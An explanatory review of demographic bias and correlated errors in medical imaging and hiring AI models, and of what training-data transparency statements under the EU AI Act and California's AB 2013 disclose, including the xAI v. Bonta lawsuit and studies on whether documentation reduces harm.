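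CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps than a conventional model trained on labelled X-rays when tested on the Boston archive, which it was trained on, but generally larger gaps on four other collections. A developer who tested only on X-rays from the original hospital would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other four.

### Does a readable race mean a biased diagnosis?

Yang and colleagues also tested whether CheXzero's representations encoded patients' age, sex and race. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen representations and tested it on X-rays from a set of 480, balanced by age, sex and race. It identified women with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, Black patients with 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three radiologists who looked at the same X-rays did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than chance on race. CheXzero's training included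 no demographic labels. Yang and colleagues suggest that the demographic information in its representations might drive the underdiagnosis.

Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*. They froze Rad-DINO, another chest X-ray encoder, and trained classifiers for eight findings on features from different sets of its 12 layers. They also measured how well each version revealed patients' race.

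| Layers used | AUC for race | AUC for pneumonia | Accuracy gaps between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.84 | Among the largest |
| 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.84 | Smaller |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.95 | 0.85 | Smaller |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.86 | Among the largest |

The early layers encoded race most weakly but still gave some of the largest gaps. The last row combines strong encoding with large gaps, so the gaps neither grow nor shrink consistently as encoding gets stronger.

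This can happen because a classifier need not use everything in a representation. The final layer of the surgeon classifier, for example, did not use the stereotype in its encoder. A high AUC for race therefore means that a shortcut is available, but a separate experiment is needed to show whether the classifier uses it.

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, ran such an experiment on three frozen encoders, including Rad-DINO. They erased from the representations all the information a linear classifier could use to recover sex, race or age. The underdiagnosis gaps between age groups shrank, so in this case the encoded information did contribute to the harm. Together, the two studies suggest that harm cannot generally be inferred from encoding, although the inference can hold for a particular attribute and task.

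Gupta and colleagues used one hospital's data and measured disparities only by AUC, which can be the same for two groups even when their rates of missed disease are very different.

### Gaps that arise at the decision threshold

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients. A working tool also needs a threshold, a score above which it flags the X-ray. Suppose a tool ranks patients equally well in groups A and B but gives everyone in group B a score half a point lower. Within each group, the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and ill patients score 2 points higher on average.

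| Group | Threshold | AUC | Healthy patients flagged | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 1.0 | 0.92 | 7% | 31% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.92 | 16% | 16% |

With a shared threshold, the tool misses almost twice as many ill patients in group B. Lowering group B's threshold removes the gap without retraining.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this pattern in a test of 117 chest X-ray classifiers, which they built by combining each of nine public encoders with each of 13 findings. They tested the classifiers separately at the two hospitals that recorded race. None had a significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital, but at the shared threshold, false positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gaps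 were 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Groups with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed disease, as in the table above.

They then trained 22 encoders, some on racially balanced data, and added an untrained one with random weights. The pattern was the same. An untrained encoder can't have inherited a bias from pretraining data, so a gap of this kind is not, by itself, evidence of bias transfer. The result also gives the adapting team something to try that doesn't require access to the encoder's weights.

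The result does not overturn the earlier studies. CheXzero's errors partly fit it, since the groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. However, Glocker and colleagues also found larger gaps in AUC for Google's encoder, which Lotfinia and colleagues did not test. Their study may also have missed small differences in ranking, particularly among the 552 Hispanic patients in the test data.

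### Prevalence, labels and small groups

A model can give one group lower scores because the disease is less common in that group. Suppose 5% of young patients and 30% of old patients have a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is four times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a young patient with the shadow has a 17% chance of having the disease, and an old patient with the shadow has a 63% chance. A model that can tell age from the X-ray and estimates these probabilities correctly will flag only the old patient at a threshold of 50%. It will miss every young patient whose disease shows up only as that shadow.

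This may be why erasing demographic information narrowed the age gaps. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test set so that disease was equally common in each group, but this doesn't remove the effect, because the classifier has already learned the difference in disease rates from its training data. Whether to remove the effect is a medical judgement, since age helps predict some diseases.

Label errors can make a diagnostic tool look less accurate for one group when it isn't. Most large X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads the radiologists' reports. Suppose a diagnostic tool correctly flags 90 of 100 ill women. The labeling software also wrongly labels 20 healthy women as ill, and the tool flags 2 of them. The measured true positive rate is then 92 out of 120, or 77%, although the real rate is 90%. If the software makes fewer such mistakes on men's reports, the tool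 will seem biased against women.

When groups are small, a tool's measured accuracy can differ between them by chance. If a tool detects exactly 80% of disease in each of four groups, and a test set has 50 ill patients per group, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about 12 points on average. Chance gaps are larger when several X-rays come from the same patient than when each comes from a different patient, because a tool that misses the disease once will probably miss it again. The Boston test set that Lotfinia and colleagues used had 44,636 images from 11,179 patients, so they resampled patients rather than individual images when they tested for significance.

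A model's performance can also vary with the equipment used. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports that a model for brain scans had broadly similar AUCs across age, sex and race. The main gaps were between makes of scanner, on two types of scan. These gaps seem to have come from pretraining, since one manufacturer's machines had supplied most of the data. If hospitals that serve different communities own different scanners, the gaps could also appear as racial ones.

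### Changing only the patient's description

Researchers can remove many of these confounders by giving a model the same case several times and changing only the patient's race and sex. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues did this with 286 published diagnostic puzzles. They wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes, and gave them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models received either a written description of the images or the images themselves.

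The researchers tried three prompts. A basic prompt asked for the most likely diagnosis, a second told the model to repeat the process ten times and reconcile the results, and a third told it to think step by step. They found ten significant differences in accuracy by race and four by sex. Of these 14 differences, ten occurred with the basic prompt, four with the repeated diagnosis and none with step-by-step reasoning. Black patients received the less accurate diagnoses in four of the ten racial differences, more often than any other group.

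Horiuchi and colleagues offer thin evidence for their conclusions that the models are biased and that step-by-step prompting may help. They ran 288 comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and at the usual 5% level about 14 would be significant by chance. The accuracy figures were also close together. With written descriptions, GPT-5 was right 80.5% to 82.3% of the time across every group and prompt. So the study gives little sign of a large bias triggered by a stated race or sex. It couldn't detect a bias triggered by the images, because they stayed the same in all eight versions.

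### When every system fails the same person

Testing one tool at a time also leaves out how its errors combine with those of other tools. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the term algorithmic monoculture for a situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extend it to systems that share parts, such as training data or a pretrained model. The harm that concerns them is outcome homogenisation, in which the same people get a bad result from every system they encounter. They measure it as a ratio:

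$$\text{outcome homogenisation} = \frac{\text{observed share of people whom every system fails}}{\text{share expected if errors were independent}}$$

Suppose a hospital uses three diagnostic tools on 100,000 patients, and each tool misdiagnoses 10% of them. If the errors are independent, all three tools will misdiagnose about 0.1% of the patients (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or 100 people. If a flaw in a shared encoder causes every error, all three may misdiagnose the same 10,000.

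| Number of tools that fail the patient | Patients, independent errors | Patients, fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72,900 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 24,300 | 0 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,000 |

Each hospital makes 30,000 errors, and each tool is 90% accurate in both. The ratio is 1 in the first hospital and 100 in the second. More patients in the second hospital experience no errors, but 10,000 have no tool that works for them. For these patients, a second opinion from another tool built on the same encoder would give false reassurance.

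The highest possible ratio depends on the error rates, so ratios are hard to compare between systems with very different accuracy. With three tools that are each wrong 30% of the time, for example, the highest possible ratio is only about 11 (30% divided by 2.7%).

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the systems share anything, because some cases are hard for every system. Suppose a fifth of X-rays are blurred, and three unrelated tools each misread 40% of the blurred ones and 2.5% of the rest. Each tool is wrong 10% of the time overall, so we would expect all three to fail together on 0.1% of X-rays if their errors were independent overall. They actually fail together on about 1.3%, which makes the ratio 13, even though their errors are independent within each type of image.

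*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured joint failures in commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It used 11 datasets, each with three competing systems. The table shows four of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All three expected to fail | All three failed | Ratio |
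|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB, emotion in faces | 28%, 34%, 39% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT, spoken digits | 22%, 26%, 47% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| IMDB, sentiment of film reviews | 14%, 22%, 48% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| WAIMAI, sentiment of text | 11%, 15%, 18% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |

In all 11 datasets, the systems failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Toups and colleagues suspect that shared data or components are the cause, but they couldn't check because the companies disclose so little about their systems. Some of the overlap occurs because certain inputs are harder than others. On one set of faces, joint failures were more common where human annotators disagreed, though they also occurred on faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

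Better models did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one company's system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on cases that both competitors got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have fixed.

Toups and colleagues also examined two models that classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than independent errors would predict on the darkest skin, and 1.5 points less often on the lightest. Two dermatologists' shared errors showed no significant difference by skin tone. But their errors overlapped more than the models' did overall, so replacing software with doctors wouldn't necessarily give a patient a more independent second opinion.

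### Does sharing a pretrained model raise the ratio?

Bommasani and colleagues directly tested the effect of sharing. They first trained simple classifiers for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from US census records. In one version, all the classifiers learned from the same people's records, and in the other, each learned from different people's records. Sharing the records usually raised the ratio, while error rates stayed nearly the same.

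Sharing a pretrained model had less predictable effects. For two tasks on celebrity photographs, detecting earrings and detecting necklaces, the researchers compared classifiers built on CLIP with classifiers of the same design trained from scratch. The overlap ratio was highest for the models trained from scratch, lower for CLIP with frozen features, and lowest for CLIP with full fine-tuning, although the researchers had expected CLIP to make the errors overlap more.

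They suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up the same quirks because they had seen only the celebrity photographs. CLIP's much broader pretraining may have protected against this. So if a hospital with a small archive avoided a shared pretrained model and trained every tool on that archive alone, the tools' errors might overlap more.

How teams adapt the model had a more consistent effect. Frozen features gave a higher ratio than fine-tuning, both for the photographs and for four text tasks built on RoBERTa. The text tasks had no individuals in common, so that comparison was between groups. These results fit how frozen features work, since every classifier receives the same representation, with the same details missing. Neither experiment involved medicine, and the tasks in both were far less serious than a diagnosis.

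### Correlated errors in hiring

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. As models improve, employers who buy from different suppliers may therefore get less diversity than they expect.

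The researchers also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to rate real résumés. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were surely unsuitable for the job, so not all of the exclusions were mistakes.

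In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked at where such agreement comes from. They tested ten open models from different developers, each in its raw and post-trained versions. The models chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied the race, sex and age that one applicant's profile suggested. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If a separate coin toss had decided each model's preference, about 1% of applicants would have counted as excluded.

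The raw models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications. On average, the correlation between two models' choices, leaving demographics aside, rose by 0.38 after post-training, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. Post-trained models were better at picking applicants whose skills and experience matched the job, so they also tended to reject the same people.

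Demographic bias affected who was excluded. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones, and post-training worsened the bias against older applicants in eight of the ten models. The raw models excluded far fewer people, although they had presumably learned from much of the same web text. This suggests that a large part of the problem in this experiment arose after pretraining.

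All these figures depend on what counts as independent. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear if researchers choose a different baseline, or a different set of models and questions. A baseline that allows for some applicants being stronger than others would make the hiring ratios much smaller, but it wouldn't change the number of people every firm rejects.

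More exclusion also doesn't necessarily leave applicants worse off as a whole. When Kim and colleagues gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose between offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model. Strong candidates received several offers and took the best, and the firms they turned down hired someone else. Medicine has no equivalent, because when every tool misses a patient's disease, no one else gains a diagnosis.

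## What do transparency statements disclose about training data?

Neither Glocker and colleagues nor Toups and colleagues could check whether training data explained the failures they found, because the companies had published too little about it. Since 2018, researchers have proposed standard documents for disclosing this information, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. Developers mostly describe where the data came from and say little about which people are in it.

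### What each format covers

Gebru and colleagues sort the questions in a datasheet into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Under composition, they ask whether the dataset is a sample of something larger, whether the sample is representative, and how its creators checked that it was. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also oppose automating datasheets, because they want writing one to make a dataset's creators reconsider what they are collecting.

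Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, document collections of text or speech and cover people in more detail than other transparency statements do. The dataset's makers describe the language variety and give the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers or writers, and of the annotators who labelled the data. For a hate-speech dataset, this could reveal that no annotator was likely to know African American English. The format suits a few thousand recorded conversations better than a web crawl, because nobody knows who wrote most of the pages in a crawl.

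A model card describes a model, so training data is only one of its topics. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the format in 2019, emphasized test results broken down by group. They accepted that some developers could not describe their training data in full, but asked for at least the distribution of groups in it. Data cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, cover many of the same topics as datasheets. Data cards arrange the answers in layers, from a quick overview to technical detail, so that a product manager and an engineer can use the same document.

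Impact statements are sections of research papers that discuss the wider consequences of the work. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring them in 2020. Its guidance suggested covering who the research might disadvantage and whether the method exploits biases in the data. Authors answered in free text and did not have to describe the composition of any dataset. A year later the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

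### A useful answer and a useless one

In answering the datasheet question about subpopulations, a dataset's makers are meant to give the size of each group and explain how they identified it. A hospital describing an archive of 200,000 chest X-rays could instead answer that the archive "reflects a diverse patient population of all backgrounds", which would give nobody a basis for choosing or rejecting it.

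A useful answer would read more like this: "Patients stated their sex and race at registration, and race is missing for 8% of them. Black patients account for 10,000 images, or 5% of the total. No patient is under 18. Of the 9,000 images labelled as showing a collapsed lung, 360 come from Black patients, and 290 of those also show a chest drain."

From the last sentence, a team can work out that the archive has only 70 images of Black patients with a collapsed lung and no drain. If the team sets aside a fifth of them for testing, it has 14 test images, and each additional missed case lowers the measured true positive rate by seven percentage points. The team therefore knows before training that it needs more images from elsewhere. It also knows that the race labels come from the patients themselves, not from software guesses.

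### Model cards in 2022

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of what developers fill in on model cards, but its data are now dated. It covers every model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of October 2022. It reports that 44.2% of the 74,970 models had a card, although its own count of 32,111 cards works out at 42.8%. The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads.

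| Section of the card | Filled in, all cards | Filled in, 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

A filled-in section may not mention data. Only 32.7% of the training sections described the training data, while 39.5% gave technical settings such as the batch size. Of the limitations sections, 30.1% discussed limits of the data, such as bias or poor coverage. Multiplying these rates by the share of cards that filled in each section suggests that about 24% of all cards described the training data in the training section and about 5% discussed its weaknesses in the limitations section. These figures are rough because Liang and colleagues used software to find the sections by keyword and sort sentences by topic.

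Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of the limitations sections, and in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. In a typical one, developers warn that the model is not a clinical diagnostic tool. Some developers also warned that their model might have inherited biases from the model it was built on, such as BERT, an early language model from Google. Such a warning is accurate, but users can't tell from it which biases to test for.

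The evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set, although model cards were originally meant to report results by group. Model-building tools had generated about 85% of the environmental sections from a template. Liang and colleagues welcome this because it makes developers more aware of their emissions, whereas Gebru and colleagues wanted documentation to stay manual. Software can calculate emissions but can't easily detect gaps in a dataset, such as a lack of children.

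The largest developers are not much more open. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Part of the fall may come from new criteria and companies added to the index. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about.

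### The European Union's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open model, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce it through its AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

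The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for summarizing training data and gives the reasons for it. It lists copyright and data protection first, but also includes non-discrimination. The summary should let companies that build on a model assess the diversity of its data and take measures against discrimination where appropriate.

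| Kind of data | What the developer must publish | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets (each over 3% of the public data of its type) | Name, link and general approach to selecting parts of it | Its share of the training data |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio | Suppliers and contents |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names not yet public |
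| Scraped pages | Crawlers, dates, types of content and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | The remaining domains and the amount from each |
| Data from users | Whether there is any, and which services it came from | The amount and who the users are |
| AI-generated data | The general-purpose models that produced it, if on the market, and information about any others | The amount |

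Only two fields in the template mention the people in the data. One is for the "demographic specificities" of the data as a whole, but only where this information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. The other is for a description of scraped content, including its geographical, linguistic or demographic characteristics. No field covers the size of any group, known biases or test results by group. Developers must describe how they remove illegal content, but that section excludes data selection aimed at making a model more capable.

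Transparency statements give the total size of the training data as one of three ranges. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another. The Commission says it kept such details coarse to protect trade secrets.

Under the rules, a company that modifies someone else's model enough to count as its provider has to name the original model but describe only the data it added. A customer who wants to know about the pretraining data then has to look for the original developer's summary, which may not exist until August 2027 for an older model.

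A different part of the AI Act does require developers of high-risk systems, such as recruitment software and many medical devices, to examine data for bias. The resulting records are mainly for regulators. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

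### How developers have filled in the template

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish summaries of training content began, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026).

The five documents were graded on up to 242 items. Each item was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and important items were given more weight. "Transparency" here means that the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. "Usefulness" means that people can find and understand it.

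| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

These scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much a reader learns. The template requires very little information about licensed data. Bria AI trained only on such data, so it could score 100% for transparency on private data without naming a supplier. SpeakLeash lost points for sending readers to research papers for its list of public datasets, but it also used an optional field to explain that the data came from Polish and EU legal and administrative sources. It added that the data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two regional languages of Poland, which is useful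 information for a developer who needs a model for Kashubian speakers.

Microsoft's document contains a useless answer to the question of whether the company had used public data to train the model. Microsoft answered that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". However, Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary and may not have meant it as one.

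Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. In August, the AI Accountability Lab, the research group of two of the three authors, counted 39 summaries and found 20 missing in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. OpenAI, for instance, had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. The lab's later tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. In it, the lab criticizes vague and incomplete answers and cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

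OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model's release in September, shows what a leading developer discloses now that fines are possible. OpenAI trained the model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and it doesn't say which parts it selected. Instead of the list of domain names, it gives types of site, such as research repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals". When asked whether it licenses data from rights holders, OpenAI added an "other" box to the "yes" and "no" options and ticked that.

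In the field for demographic characteristics, OpenAI writes that the data "aims to provide broad topical, geographic, linguistic, and format coverage". This describes an intention and gives no information about any group of people. The entry on languages is slightly more informative. It reports "strong English coverage" and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages, but gives no percentages.

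The entry on AI-generated data is probably the most useful for tracing bias. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models whose output it used for training. Proskurina and colleagues found that a gender gap can grow when a small model trains on generated text, so anyone testing GPT-6 Astra has reason to check for biases already known from those three models. At least one of the three has its own summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), which the company dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began.

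### California's twelve topics

California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer of a generative AI system must describe the system's training data on its website before making the system available to Californians, even for free. The requirement also covers systems released since the start of 2022. An encoder like Google's, which only turns X-rays into numbers, appears to fall outside the law because it isn't generative.

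Companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model may also have to comply with California's law. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026), in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, explain that the law applies to such companies, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises them to check whether they are covered. But the statute refers to data "used by the developer", so a company that fine-tunes an open model would apparently have to describe only the data it used for fine-tuning, much as in the EU.

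*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the twelve topics. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which is a few paragraphs long and covers all the company's systems at once.

| Topic in the statute | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers and researchers; no owner named |
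| How the data serve the system's purpose | They help the systems understand language and the world |
| Number of data points | "Trillions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| Copyright or other protection | Some data may be under copyright, some is in the public domain |
| Purchase or licensing | Partners give access to data; nothing on whether OpenAI pays or holds a licence |
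| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Cleaning and processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| Dates of collection | From about 2018, and continuing |
| First use in development | 2021 |
| AI-generated data | Yes |

OpenAI's statement touches on every topic, but several of its answers could apply to almost any developer of large models. One date also conflicts with the company's EU summary, which lists about March 2013 as the start of its web crawling. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the 2013 date may refer to pages that someone else collected.

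The twelve topics do not include bias or who appears in the data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, confirms that the statute does not require developers to report on bias or on measures against it. Developers may volunteer such information. OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, longer reports on particular models, for more about how it develops its systems.

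The statute's wording makes it hard to demand more. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup points out that an earlier version of the bill called for a "description of each dataset", which legislators replaced with a "high-level summary". The firm says a single summary of all the datasets arguably falls short of the law's purpose, because a reader can't tell who supplied what. Companies have nevertheless taken the lenient reading. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped well short of describing individual datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) follows the statute's list item by item, which makes it easier to check, but under sources and owners it lists only "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets".

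AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expects any enforcement to go through California's general unfair competition law, probably at the discretion of the state's attorney general. The attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026.

### xAI v. Bonta

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and now calls itself SpaceXAI, has sued the attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the law. It argues that the law is too vague, forces the company to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. It says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

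In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which the state can regulate more easily than other speech. He also faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

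xAI appealed. In its opening brief, as MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports, it argued that the only interest California had put forward was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had found insufficient. California replied that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and work out where biases or limitations might come from. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supported the state. In the brief it describes in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that the law informs users without unduly burdening xAI's speech.

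Both sides have therefore brought bias into a dispute over a law that never mentions it. US courts apply a lenient test to rules that make companies disclose "purely factual and non-controversial" information. xAI suggests that concern about bias partly motivated the law, which would make the disclosures politically controversial and subject to a stricter test. If judges accept that reasoning, a law that explicitly required developers to disclose information about bias would be harder to defend than AB 2013.

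xAI's trade-secret claim gives California a reason to accept vague disclosures. Sokhansanj notes that if the state accepts disclosures as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that complying would reveal anything valuable. According to Popular AI, xAI has published a California disclosure that describes its sources in similarly broad groups.

The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026, and Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to suspend the law for xAI while the main case is pending, and Bernal has paused that case until the court rules. Developers must keep publishing their summaries in the meantime. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could undermine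 other disclosure laws across the United States.

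## Does documenting the data reduce harm?

The EU's training-data summaries are meant partly to help companies prevent discrimination. A document can protect a patient or a job applicant only if someone on the team adapting the model reads it and notices a problem that matters for the team's own task. The team must then respond, for example by collecting more images or choosing another model, and the change must make the system work better for the people it was failing.

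Losses at each step multiply. Suppose 100 teams build on an encoder that represents Black patients poorly, and its model card includes figures that show this. Suppose also that 60 teams read the card, 30 of them notice the problem, 10 of those change their plans, and five of those end up with a better tool. If all 60 readers noticed the problem and the later rates stayed the same, the number of teams with a better tool would rise only to 10.

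*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies, and found that evidence directly linking documentation to better governance "is limited". The studies tested practitioners in a laboratory, examined their work in companies or analysed published documents, and none of these methods measures how a finished system affects people.

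No study in that review, and none of the later experiments described below, measured harm to people with and without data documentation. Such a study may exist, since Winecoff and Bogen found their sources by following references and asking experts rather than searching exhaustively. For now, the claim that documentation reduces harm rests on evidence about separate steps in the chain from documentation to reduced harm.

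### Do teams read the documents?

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 14 people who worked with machine learning at one large technology company. They said that colleagues tended to skim documentation. According to one, most "glance at the wiki page" and then arrange a meeting to ask their questions. Several thought the code that produced a dataset was its best documentation. Code can show which rows a script deleted, but it won't show that a hospital's patients were mostly White unless someone recorded that.

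The participants mainly wanted documentation so they could check whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset. They gave less thought to whether the dataset was suitable and what might go wrong. One team started recording where its data came from after missing records had left it with a dataset it couldn't use. So documentation can affect decisions, but that team was concerned with provenance rather than bias.

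Heger and colleagues also had the participants answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they knew. None connected the questions with responsible AI until an interviewer prompted them, and some needed more than one prompt. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for. The researchers did not design this exercise to evaluate datasheets. Some of the difficulty may come from giving participants all the questions at once, which Gebru and colleagues never intended.

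People who look for information about groups don't always find it. For *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who worked with voice recordings or similar data and examined the documents for nine voice datasets. One participant needed a balance of male and female speakers to train a system and to test it on each sex, but said the information was sometimes buried in the dataset and sometimes missing. The documents described the nine datasets so differently that a team could not easily compare them.

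These interviews explain how documents go unread or unused, but they are too few, and too concentrated in particular workplaces, to estimate how often.

### Do readers notice the problem?

The most direct test of datasheets is an experiment with 23 machine-learning engineers in Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). The engineers had to plan a system that would detect faces on a jewellery chain's security cameras, then recognise repeat offenders and eventually predict suspicious behaviour. All of them received 171 photographs to consider as training data, which Boyd had chosen so that 71% showed people who appeared to be men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white.

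Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. It stated that the images came from a website whose users were mostly white and male, and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use. The engineers worked on the problem for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues.

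| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without a datasheet (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 read at least part of the datasheet. The one who didn't was the only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue. Of the seven who raised an issue unprompted, four first did so while reading the datasheet. One began to wonder about racial bias while reading a technical passage about how the images were sampled, so even a plain description of the data can lead a reader to think about bias.

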